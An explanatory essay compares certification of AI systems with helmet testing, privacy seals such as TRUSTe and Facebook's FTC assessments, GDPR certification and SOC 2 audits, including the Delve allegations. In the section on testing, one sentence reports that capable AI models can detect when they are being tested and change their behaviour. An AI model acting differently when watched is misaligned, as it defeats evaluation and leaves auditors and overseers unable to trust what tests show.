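# Auditing and certifying algorithms for fairness and transparency, and why AI is harder to certify than privacy, security or safety

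## What audits and certificates claim, and what makes them reliable

An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated criterion and ends in a report. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. People rely on both when they cannot check for themselves. Few passengers can inspect an aircraft, for example, and few investors can go through a company's books. More recently, lawmakers, companies and researchers have tried to extend audits and certification to algorithms, such as software that ranks job applicants or predicts who will repay a loan. Some want to know whether the software treats groups of people fairly, and others want to know whether outsiders can find out how it works. They disagree about how much such an audit can establish.

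### The vocabulary, with a bicycle helmet

Bicycle helmets are a good first example because the check is simple. In the United States, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets the rules. Under the procedure in CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, the tester takes at least eight helmets of each size of a model and keeps two at room temperature, two at about −15 °C, two at about 50 °C and two under water. The tester then straps each helmet to a dummy head with an instrument inside and drops it about two metres onto a flat anvil, or about 1.2 metres onto one shaped like a hemisphere or a kerbstone. The helmet fails if the peak acceleration for any sample is above 300 g, which is 300 times the acceleration due to gravity.

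The 300 g limit is the criterion. Measuring the helmets against that limit is an audit in the broad sense of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by two international standards bodies. An auditor, in that sense, gathers information about a thing and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. If the thing meets them, somebody can issue a statement saying so, called an attestation. The helmet's attestation is a label with the maker's name, the month of manufacture and a way to identify the production lot. An attestation conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC add that it does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

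It matters who does the checking. A maker that tests its own helmets is doing a first-party audit. A bicycle-hire firm that tests a batch before buying it is doing a second-party audit, because it has an interest in using the helmets. A third-party audit comes from a body with no stake in making or using them. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for a third party's attestation and call the maker's own attestation a "declaration". By that usage, the American helmet label is a declaration because the manufacturer or importer issues it, although CPSC calls it a certification. The rules are stricter for children's products. Under CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing*, an outside laboratory whose accreditation the agency has accepted must do the tests.

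Accreditation is official recognition that a tester or certifier is competent to do the work. An accreditor assesses the laboratory that tests helmets, for example, not the helmets themselves. In most countries accreditation is voluntary, according to *What is certification?* (2021), a short guide from what was then the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). A certifier can therefore often operate without being accredited.

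A third-party laboratory may still take its fee from the helmet maker. ISO/IEC's test is whether the maker controls the auditor, so a consultant who works under the maker's control is a first-party auditor even if the maker does not employ them. Writers on AI often define these terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, defines a second-party auditor as a contractor of the company under audit, and a third-party auditor as one with no contract with that company, such as a newspaper that investigates a tool on its own initiative. The same paid audit can thus be "third-party" under ISO/IEC's definition and "second-party" under the survey's. ISO/IEC's wider definition of "third-party" is more useful for comparing AI with older trades, where the auditee (the company or agency whose system is under audit) often pays an otherwise independent auditor.

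### Process, product and outcome

Suppose the helmet maker wants a certificate to show its customers. A management system certificate would cover how it runs the factory, such as whether it inspects its materials, records faults and follows up complaints. A product certificate would state that this model stays under 300 g. An outcome certificate would state that people who wear the helmet suffer fewer head injuries, and someone would have to follow riders for years before issuing it.

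Customers easily mistake a process certificate for a product certificate. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns of this for food. ISO 22000 is a standard for how a firm manages food safety. Certification does not cover the firm's products, so a certified firm may still have to recall them. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. That certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work, but not any particular AI system, and it does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act.

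In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) scored ten instruments for governing AI, from UNESCO's guidance to a Swiss consumer label. Most did well on process, but none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. The scores are their own judgement, and they were arguing for a new kind of certification that would require such evidence. They compare AI with a car, which people trust for how it performs as well as for how it was built. The comparison only partly supports their case, because a crash test measures the car and not deaths on the road. The car's certificate is a product certificate, like a helmet's, whereas an outcome certificate for AI would require evidence of its effects on people, which helmet certification has never required. The analogy is stronger where they point out that somebody keeps a record of accidents once the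 car is on the road.

### What a learned model is, and what the standards ask of it

Much of the software in dispute relies on machine learning. Take a lender that wants to predict who will repay. A programmer could write a rule by hand, for example to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income. With machine learning the programmer writes only the form of the rule, such as

score = a × income + b × debt + c × years in current job

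and leaves a, b and c blank. A fitting procedure then goes through thousands of old loans, for which the lender knows the result, and adjusts the three numbers until the scores match what happened as closely as possible. The rule with its numbers filled in is the model. Nobody sat down and decided how heavily debt should count. Large models work on the same principle, with millions or billions of numbers in place of three, and mostly without a handy name like "debt" to tell a reader what each number does.

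A model of this kind can reproduce whatever was in the old records, including the prejudices of past loan officers, and reading the model may do little to reveal them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper on algorithm audits, warns that publishing the code is not enough, because it is hard to show how a model gets from old data to a new prediction.

A fairness standard concerns how a model's results differ between groups. If a hiring tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, the women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's. Whoever writes the standard must decide whether this ratio is the right measure and how low it may fall. They could instead compare mistakes, such as how many men and how many women the tool turned away who would have done the job well.

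Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a transparency standard should require information in forms an auditor can read and check, such as notices to users, logs with fixed fields and a short public summary of what the system is for and where it fails. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish transparency from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions, and from auditability, which means that someone independent can examine it against a standard. A bank that opens its model to an auditor in confidence and publishes nothing has an auditable model that is opaque to its customers. Passing a transparency audit is also no evidence of fairness, because a lender can document everything about a model that refuses women twice as often as men.

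### Six questions to ask of any certificate

How much a certificate is worth depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Is the criterion settled?
2. Does the certified thing stay the same?
3. Can the auditor see enough?
4. Does the test predict behaviour in use?
5. Who chooses and pays the auditor?
6. What follows from failing?

A helmet's safety criterion is a number, and two laboratories that disagree can repeat the drop test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) aims to make AI audits similarly checkable, with public criteria concrete enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each. It acknowledges that experts still disagree about how to define fairness in numbers. Even with an agreed definition, the acceptable threshold would depend on the use. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable for filtering posts on a website would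 be unacceptable for medical diagnosis. A general AI standard can therefore specify what to measure, but someone in each sector has to set the limit.

A certificate can become outdated when the product changes. A helmet changes little until it is in a crash. It may then be useless without looking damaged, so the maker has to print a warning on it telling the owner to destroy it or send it back. AI models change in ordinary use, because developers update them and the people and data they are used with change too. Both count as drift. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for regular outside audits of the companies with the most capable models, and warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers have even updated models during an evaluation, which spoiled the results. Older certification fields handle change through surveillance,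 the ISO/IEC term for repeating checks to keep a certificate valid. Bisconti and Galisai want something similar for AI, but a full evaluation after every update could cost too much, so a standard would have to specify in advance which changes require a new evaluation.

A laboratory can cut a helmet in half to inspect it, but an AI auditor often has only black-box access, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, and often its code and training data. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside evaluators of the leading models had only black-box access and rarely if ever saw training data. Sometimes there is also little documentation to request, since developers in a hurry tend to treat it as optional, as Verma and colleagues note. Even with full access, auditors of many AI systems have to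 rely on tests, because nobody can yet explain how these systems work in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety.

The helmet's biggest advantage is in testing. Helmets of one model are nearly alike and the anvils resemble real pavements and kerbs, so testing eight samples gives decent evidence about thousands. A learned model can give different outputs to the same input, and Bisconti and Galisai report that small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance. They propose that testers repeat the runs under varied conditions and report how far the measurements spread, instead of looking for identical outputs. That should deal with randomness, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise a problem it would not solve. The most capable models, unlike helmets, can increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

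How an auditor is chosen and paid has little to do with technology. A company that picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one, which accountants call opinion shopping. An auditor can also grow too close to a client, as Enron's did while earning $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, whose authors have carried out bias audits of hiring tools, reports that almost nothing stops an AI auditor from winning customers by making the audit easy to pass.

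Tests and audits also differ in their consequences. A helmet that fails the tests violates federal law. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that described some of its decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". According to the German Marshall Fund, the company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them, and no mechanism required it to adopt any.

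### Is AI a special case?

A learned model is harder to certify than a helmet because the criterion is less clear, the model is more likely to change after testing, auditors have less access to what they need to examine, and test results are a weaker guide to performance in use. Bisconti and Galisai argue more generally that a standard assumes there are stable methods that independent people can apply with consistent results, and that AI casts doubt on this assumption. If this is the main problem, AI certificates will stay weak until measurement methods improve, even if the auditors are honest.

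A rival claim is that most failures, in every field, come from who chooses and pays the auditor and from what happens after a bad result. The evidence comes from fields where measurement is mature, such as aviation. Brundage and colleagues describe the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. Aviation had decades of detailed standards, but the US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from management. The case does not support this claim alone, because Brundage and colleagues also conclude from it that overseers cannot check what they do not understand, which is closer to the problem of access.

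Critics use the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for weak audits that lend a company credit without real scrutiny. The German Marshall Fund's paper gives the example of a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The assessment suggested perfect compliance while courts were ruling against Google's services, in some cases over possible breaches of wiretapping law. One can equally blame the incentives, since the company has to obtain the assessment itself in such settlements, and the criterion, since this type of assessment measures a firm against its own goals.

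If measurement is the main obstacle, certificates for privacy, security and workplace safety should have a clearly better record than those for AI, and better tests should help even where the auditee picks the auditor. If incentives are the main obstacle, the older certificates should fail in much the same way as those for AI, and changing who pays the auditor should change what auditors report even if the tests stay the same. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a vague criterion lets an auditor who wants to please a client do so and makes the auditor's opinion hard to disprove afterwards.

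## Privacy: the TRUSTe seal and the assessments of Facebook

Privacy certification provides a first test of these two explanations. Certifiers have checked privacy practices since the 1990s, and much of what they check is easy to observe, such as the promises a website makes to its visitors and the information it asks them to enter.

### How a web seal worked

TRUSTe, which started as a Californian non-profit in June 1997, became the best-known certifier of websites. A site paid it a yearly fee and described how it handled personal data. TRUSTe then checked whether the site followed its own published privacy policy and met a list of programme requirements. A site that passed displayed a badge, which visitors could click to confirm that it was genuine. The FTC's 2015 complaint against the company, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, says that TRUSTe's checks included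 scanning software, interviews with the client and manual tests of the site.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes a less thorough process. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, had a small staff and relied mainly on applicants' self-reports and users' complaints. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. Some of its later rules repeated existing obligations, such as the federal requirement for an unsubscribe function. One listed member, Maxmoolah, had a policy that let it share visitors' email addresses. A tester who gave the site a single address received 485 emails a week from a wide variety of senders. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints about its members since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

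### Were certified sites safer?

Edelman wanted to know whether a visitor who saw the badge had reason to trust the site more. By Bayes' rule,

P(trustworthy | seal) = P(seal | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) / P(seal)

so the seal is good news only if P(seal | trustworthy) is greater than P(seal). Since P(seal) is an average over good and bad sites, trustworthy sites have to hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do.

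To find out which sites were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots visited websites and tested them. The robots entered a different email address in every form they found and counted the messages that came back. They also installed every program a site offered, each on a separate virtual computer, which they then scanned for spyware. Edelman applied the resulting ratings to about half a million of the most visited sites.

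| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most sites with the TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's members tended to run more complicated websites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The association was weaker but still statistically significant.

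TRUSTe had replied to an earlier version in 2006. It argued that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad members Edelman had named was on its list because of a database error and had never held a seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

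The complaint about SiteAdvisor is partly justified. TRUSTe's website seal didn't restrict downloads or the volume of email, so a site could fail Edelman's test while following every rule it had agreed to. His study measures sites against what visitors probably thought the seal meant. But TRUSTe could also miss breaches of a site's own privacy policy, which the seal did cover. Edelman recounts that TRUSTe cleared a company called Gratis Internet after user complaints in 2004. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, which its policy prohibited.

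### Why a lax seal attracts the worst applicants

Economists call it adverse selection when the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side least wants, as when bad drivers buy more car insurance than good ones. Suppose a seal costs $5,000. A well-known shop might gain only $1,000 in extra sales from it, because its customers already trust it. An obscure site that makes its money by selling email addresses might gain $20,000. If the certifier checks very little, both would pass, but only the second has a reason to apply. A strict check would remove that reason, because the site would have to give up its business to qualify.

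The certifier has little short-run reason to be strict, because it earns a fee for each site it certifies and nothing for a refusal. Edelman argues that visitors still trust the seal because they learn slowly, which lets later members benefit from the reputation of earlier ones. TRUSTe's founding companies were respectable, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Using old membership lists, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998, but 3.4 per cent among the 1,554 of January 2006. (The figure in the table is higher because it covers only members among the most visited sites.) He had to assume that any site that was untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so.

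BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, although with three failures among 287 sites the difference could be chance. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants. The stricter seal was probably more useful to visitors, but too few websites joined for it to survive.

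### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

TRUSTe promised to recertify every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC announced that the company would pay $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also charged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it kept certifying clients whose websites called it a non-profit.

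TRUSTe said the skipped reviews were for clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10 per cent of those it should have done. That makes the lapse look less widespread, though visitors could not tell which badges were out of date. Consumer groups called the payment, which comes to less than $200 for each missing review, "far too low" to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*.

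TRUSTe already knew how to do the reviews it missed, so the failure was not a technical one. The FTC's charges concerned only what TRUSTe told the public about its own process and status, and did not address whether the sites it certified deserved the seal. By 2017 TRUSTe had renamed itself TrustArc. The FTC (2017) approved rules for its children's privacy programme that required the company to remove the seal from any member whose annual review was late.

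### The assessments of Facebook

Unlike the websites that chose to buy a seal, Facebook was assessed under an FTC order of July 2012, which required it to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years. Facebook picked the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

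PwC used an attestation, in which the client's management describes its privacy controls in writing and the accountant gives an opinion on that description. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, thinks the assessments were probably SOC 2 reports, which companies also use for security. She quotes a security specialist who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the company builds the bar and sets its height, and the certifier confirms only that the company cleared it. Facebook told the FTC that it had adopted detailed privacy criteria from the accountants' professional body as a benchmark, but Gray found that the checklist PwC used bore no resemblance to them.

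PwC gave Facebook three clean opinions. The third covered the two years to 11 February 2017 and found that the privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* points out that Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of millions of its users. The public learned of this in 2018, and the final count was up to 87 million people. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, then obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report through a freedom of information request.

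PwC's opinion may have been accurate, because Facebook may well have operated the controls its managers had listed, but that list may have left out what mattered. PwC gave a clean opinion in its first report, from 2013, even though it noted, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, that Facebook had produced little evidence of checking the assurances it got from device makers with access to its data.

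In July 2019 the government sued Facebook for breaking the 2012 order. Its allegations included that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks, which was what PwC had been assessing. Facebook settled for $5 billion, so the FTC never had to prove this in court. A New Mexico jury later heard a case about the scandal, and in September 2026 it found that the company had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times. In October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*).

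The new order (FTC, 2019) still lets Facebook select its assessor, but both the FTC and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice. The larger changes concern evidence. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. It must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the documents and tests behind each finding, and explain why they are sufficient. It must also give the FTC its papers on request and meet the directors every quarter without management present.

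The first report under these terms came out in July 2021. The new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, assessed Facebook against principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. In more than 230 pages, it found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that there were "gaps and weaknesses". Readers outside the FTC could learn little about these, because most of the details are blacked out in the public version of Facebook's (2021) covering letter.

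This result is more informative than three clean opinions, but it is hard to say which change produced it. The criterion, the evidence and the assessor were all new, the assessor now answered to people other than management, and the programme was only six months old. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Meta's Bid To Halt FTC Hearing Over Teens' Data* explains that in 2023 the FTC cited the finding when it proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. Meta has fought the proposal since. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only a federal court has jurisdiction over the settlement. The proposal would also put the assessor under great pressure, since Meta would be selecting the firm whose approval it needed to launch new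 products.

### What a privacy certifier can check

A certifier can easily read a privacy policy, check whether a site asks for consent and, if the company cooperates, map where personal data goes within it. Gray calls such maps the key part of most privacy audits, and she found no sign of them in the redacted assessments of Google and Facebook. Certifiers can also test controls directly. One specialist she quotes contrasts checking that a company has a policy on strong passwords with trying to open an account with a weak password. SiteAdvisor's single-use email addresses are a similar test, which TRUSTe could have used to catch a site like Maxmoolah.

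Assessors find it harder to establish whether users understood what they agreed to, or what employees do with data when unobserved. What happens to data after it leaves the company is the hardest to establish. The 2019 order tries to address this by making outside app developers certify every year that they follow Facebook's terms. These certifications are also self-declarations, but Facebook must check compliance through scans, manual reviews and audits.

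TRUSTe's failures are hard to blame on measurement problems. Facebook's assessor, by contrast, had a real problem with access, because the misuse took place on other people's computers. But Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica for most of the period under review, and an assessor that relied less on management's account would have had a better chance of finding out.

### Certification under EU data protection law

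The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a certification scheme with firmer legal foundations. Under Article 42, a company can ask a certifier to check a particular use of personal data against criteria that a public authority has approved. Article 43 sets the rules for accrediting certifiers. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers only what the certifier examined, such as the login process of one online service. It must state the boundaries of that process and the version of the product, according to *GDPR certification*, a guide by the consultancy TechGDPR. A management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, does not count as GDPR certification.

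This avoids two weaknesses of the older schemes, because the holder cannot write its own criteria and customers can find out what the certificate covers. But companies still choose their certifier.

The scheme has been slow to develop. The regulation took effect in May 2018, but the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, approved the first EU-wide seal only in October 2022. That seal, Europrivacy, was open only to organisations in the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area. On 16 April 2026 the Board approved an updated version and, in a separate opinion, allowed its use as a safeguard for sending personal data abroad (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*). The Board's approvals cover the seal's criteria and don't show how many companies hold a certificate.

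A company that holds a certificate remains fully responsible for obeying the GDPR, and the authorities can still investigate and fine it. This rule makes sense because the certifier saw one process at one time, while the legal duties apply to everything the company does with personal data at all times. Also, if a certificate settled the matter, a private firm chosen by the company would in effect be deciding whether the company had broken the law. Certificate holders that transfer data abroad must also suspend the transfers themselves if they can no longer meet the standard, according to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*.

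## Security: SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

Gray suspected that PwC's assessments of Facebook were SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports. These reports are more common in information security, where software companies use them to show business customers that they look after data properly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and only a CPA firm can sign a report.

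### How a SOC 2 engagement works

Suppose a hospital won't buy a small company's payroll software without a SOC 2 report. The company first decides which of the AICPA's five categories of criteria the accountant's examination will cover: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Security is normally included, and the others are optional.

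The criteria are broad. One requires the company to remove people's access to its systems when they should no longer have it, but doesn't specify how or how quickly. The company picks the control, such as closing people's accounts within one day of their leaving. AICPA also lists "points of focus" under each criterion, but a company's controls need not address all of them, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls are enough. The company has less freedom than Facebook had, because it can't write the criteria, but it still decides much of what the auditor will test.

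As at Facebook, management then describes the system and its controls in writing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. In the example, the accountant would check whether the one-day rule exists and would work if people followed it. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Prog Leasing (2026) obtained a Type II report for its lease-to-own service that covers the year to 30 June 2025, so it gives customers no information about what happened after that. Part of the test was whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its own commitments to customers.

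An accountant can't check every event in a year and therefore takes samples. For the one-day rule, the accountant might pick 25 former employees at random and compare the date each one left with the time in the system log when the account closed. If the company misses its deadline for a share p of leavers, the chance that a sample of n contains no misses is roughly

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the accountant checks 25 leavers, a control that fails one time in five has only a 0.4 per cent chance of showing no failures. A control that fails one time in twenty has a 28 per cent chance, and the accountant would need to check about 60 leavers to bring that down to 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at exposing frequent failures than occasional ones. These figures assume that the records are genuine and the list of leavers is complete.

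The accountant lists the tests, notes any exceptions and gives an opinion, which can be clean or state that the company fell short on some criterion. There is no official pass mark. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the word "compliance", although companies that sell SOC 2 software often promise it.

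Other accountants check an accounting firm's work through peer review. A reviewer reads a selection of the firm's past engagements and judges whether they followed professional standards. In Delaware, for instance, a firm that does this kind of work must complete a review every three years to renew its licence, according to the Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*.

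### The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international alternative, a company receives a certificate. A certification body examines how the company manages information security, including how it assesses risks, which controls it has chosen to address them and whether it corrects problems. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Buyers should confirm that the certifier is accredited.

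A certificate takes a minute to read and shows little more than that the company passed and which parts of its business the audit covered. A Type II report describes each control, how the accountant tested it and what went wrong, but the company is allowed to share it only with people who know enough about the system to understand it.

### Why security suits this kind of audit

Most security controls leave records. Servers log who signed in, and software teams keep a history of who approved each change to the code. Two competent auditors who check the same 25 leavers should reach the same answer, which is much harder to ensure for a criterion like fairness. Systems change, but a Type II report covers a period of time, and buyers usually expect a new one each year.

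Security failures also tend to come out eventually, because stolen data appears for sale or the law requires the company to tell the people affected. This feedback is slow and patchy, since a badly protected company can go years without an attack. But someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never learn that the decision was wrong.

There is little good evidence on whether companies with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate suffer fewer breaches. Edelman could compare websites with and without TRUSTe's seal because the seals were public and SiteAdvisor had tested the sites in the same way. Companies share SOC 2 reports privately, and nobody tests companies' defences on the scale that SiteAdvisor tested websites. Simply counting breaches could mislead in either direction, because companies that seek a report may already care more about security, but they also tend to hold data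 that attackers want, and good logging helps them notice breaches that others would miss.

The case for these audits is therefore mostly indirect. Closing old accounts removes a known way for attackers to get in, and a company is more likely to close them if someone will check. This is a reasonable argument for real audits, but it doesn't apply to a report when nobody did the audit work.

### The Delve allegations

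Dozens of companies now sell software that helps clients prepare for SOC 2. According to the Journal of Accountancy's article, these tools can save work, for example by pulling evidence directly from a client's systems instead of relying on dozens of screenshots. Most of the vendors are not CPA firms and can't sign the reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms to which they refer clients.

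Delve was one of the fastest-growing vendors. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It promised to use AI to get clients through the SOC 2 process in days.

In December 2025, a few hundred of Delve's clients received an email warning that a Google spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Some of the recipients compared notes and published their accusations in March 2026 under the name DeepDelver. The security research firm IANS summarised the textual evidence in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, including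 a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver also alleged that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence for them was missing.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) also describes what it was like to be a client. Delve first quoted one DeepDelver member's employer $15,000 for SOC 2. When the company threatened to go elsewhere, Delve dropped the price to $6,000, including ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test. A public page listing the company's security measures was ready before the company had done any work. The company could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, along with ten standard risks and three invented security incidents. The same member admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them.

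Delve denied the allegations. It said that it doesn't issue reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them. It also said that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates, and that clients could choose their own auditors. The founders later accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences to take internal data. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, they said that some of the published material was invented and the rest selective or misleading.

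Templates could explain much of the similarity, since accountants use standard wording for opinions and a mistake in a template will appear in every copy. But they wouldn't explain why an auditor's conclusions were written before anyone had done the tests, if that happened. Some of the leaked files were drafts, however, and an auditor could have done the tests and replaced the text before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would settle this. Delve's argument that the auditors are responsible may be correct, but it isn't evidence that they did the tests.

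### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company and removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rivals. Delve said in April that it would stay in business and offered all its customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

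The allegations had not been proved by late May, when Chio (2026), the head of a company that assesses suppliers' risks, wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that at least one listed company had reportedly cited a Delve report in its filings with the US securities regulator. A class action followed the accusations, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance, connects Delve to a lawsuit over a breach at the AI company Mercor, because LiteLLM, a software supplier involved in the case, had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 documents through Delve. Neither lawsuit is evidence that the reports were false, and companies with thorough audits also get hacked.

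In May 2026, AICPA responded to the wider problem, without naming Delve, by sending peer reviewers an alert about accounting firms that use outside platforms to produce SOC 2 reports in large numbers. It considers an engagement "nonconforming" if the firm didn't adapt the work to the client's own risks, so that its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical to those for other clients. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who finds warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now pull several files, often about five, and compare them. A bad result can lead to outside checks of the firm's work. AICPA staff also planned, from June, to contact the leaders of these reviews early on.

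By this standard, Delve's defence could clear Delve but not the auditors. If hundreds of different companies received the same risk assessment and the same tests, the auditors fell short even if all the evidence was real.

AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. Its October draft would merge overlapping criteria and add points of focus on AI, such as how a company monitors its models and manages training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new version would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. In November, AICPA also proposed updates to how companies should describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Separately, it has joined an insurance start-up in offering a certification for AI systems (Bramwell, 2026,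 *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### Which checks should have caught the reports

If the allegations are true, the auditors should have been the first to notice, because professional standards require them to be independent and to form their own conclusions. DeepDelver claims that more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients went through two audit firms over six months, which Delve disputes. An accounting firm that gets most of its work from one platform has a strong reason to keep that platform happy, since it could lose most of its business rather than a single client's fee. The arrangement resembles opinion shopping, except that the platform can do it for hundreds of clients at once.

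Peer review should have been the next barrier, but it was badly suited to catching copied reports. A copied report can look good on its own, and the copying shows only when someone compares several reports. AICPA now accepts that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A firm could also sign hundreds of reports in the three years between reviews. The new comparison of about five files takes little effort and addresses the copying directly. Terry O'Brien, who sits on AICPA's SOC 2 working group, had already described the pattern in the Journal of Accountancy's February article, saying that any five reports from some high-volume providers would be identical apart from the client's logo.

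Some large buyers probably held reports from several Delve clients and could have made the same comparison, but most buyers saw one report at a time. SOC 2 reports are confidential, partly so that attackers can't study a company's defences, and this kept outsiders from noticing that the reports matched until a leak put hundreds of them in one place.

Someone could have done these checks by asking for the log behind a control or reading two reports side by side, without better technology or a clearer definition of security. Few of the people involved had much reason to. The client wanted to close a sale, the platform was selling speed, and the auditor would have earned less per hour by doing more work.

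A false report directly harms only the buyer, yet buyers often don't read the reports either. A full report can run to 80 pages, and Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that most buyers never request it or lack the expertise to judge it. That is a newsletter's impression, not a survey, but Chio, whose company sells an alternative, likewise complains that buyers ask whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report when they should ask whether the supplier does what the report describes.

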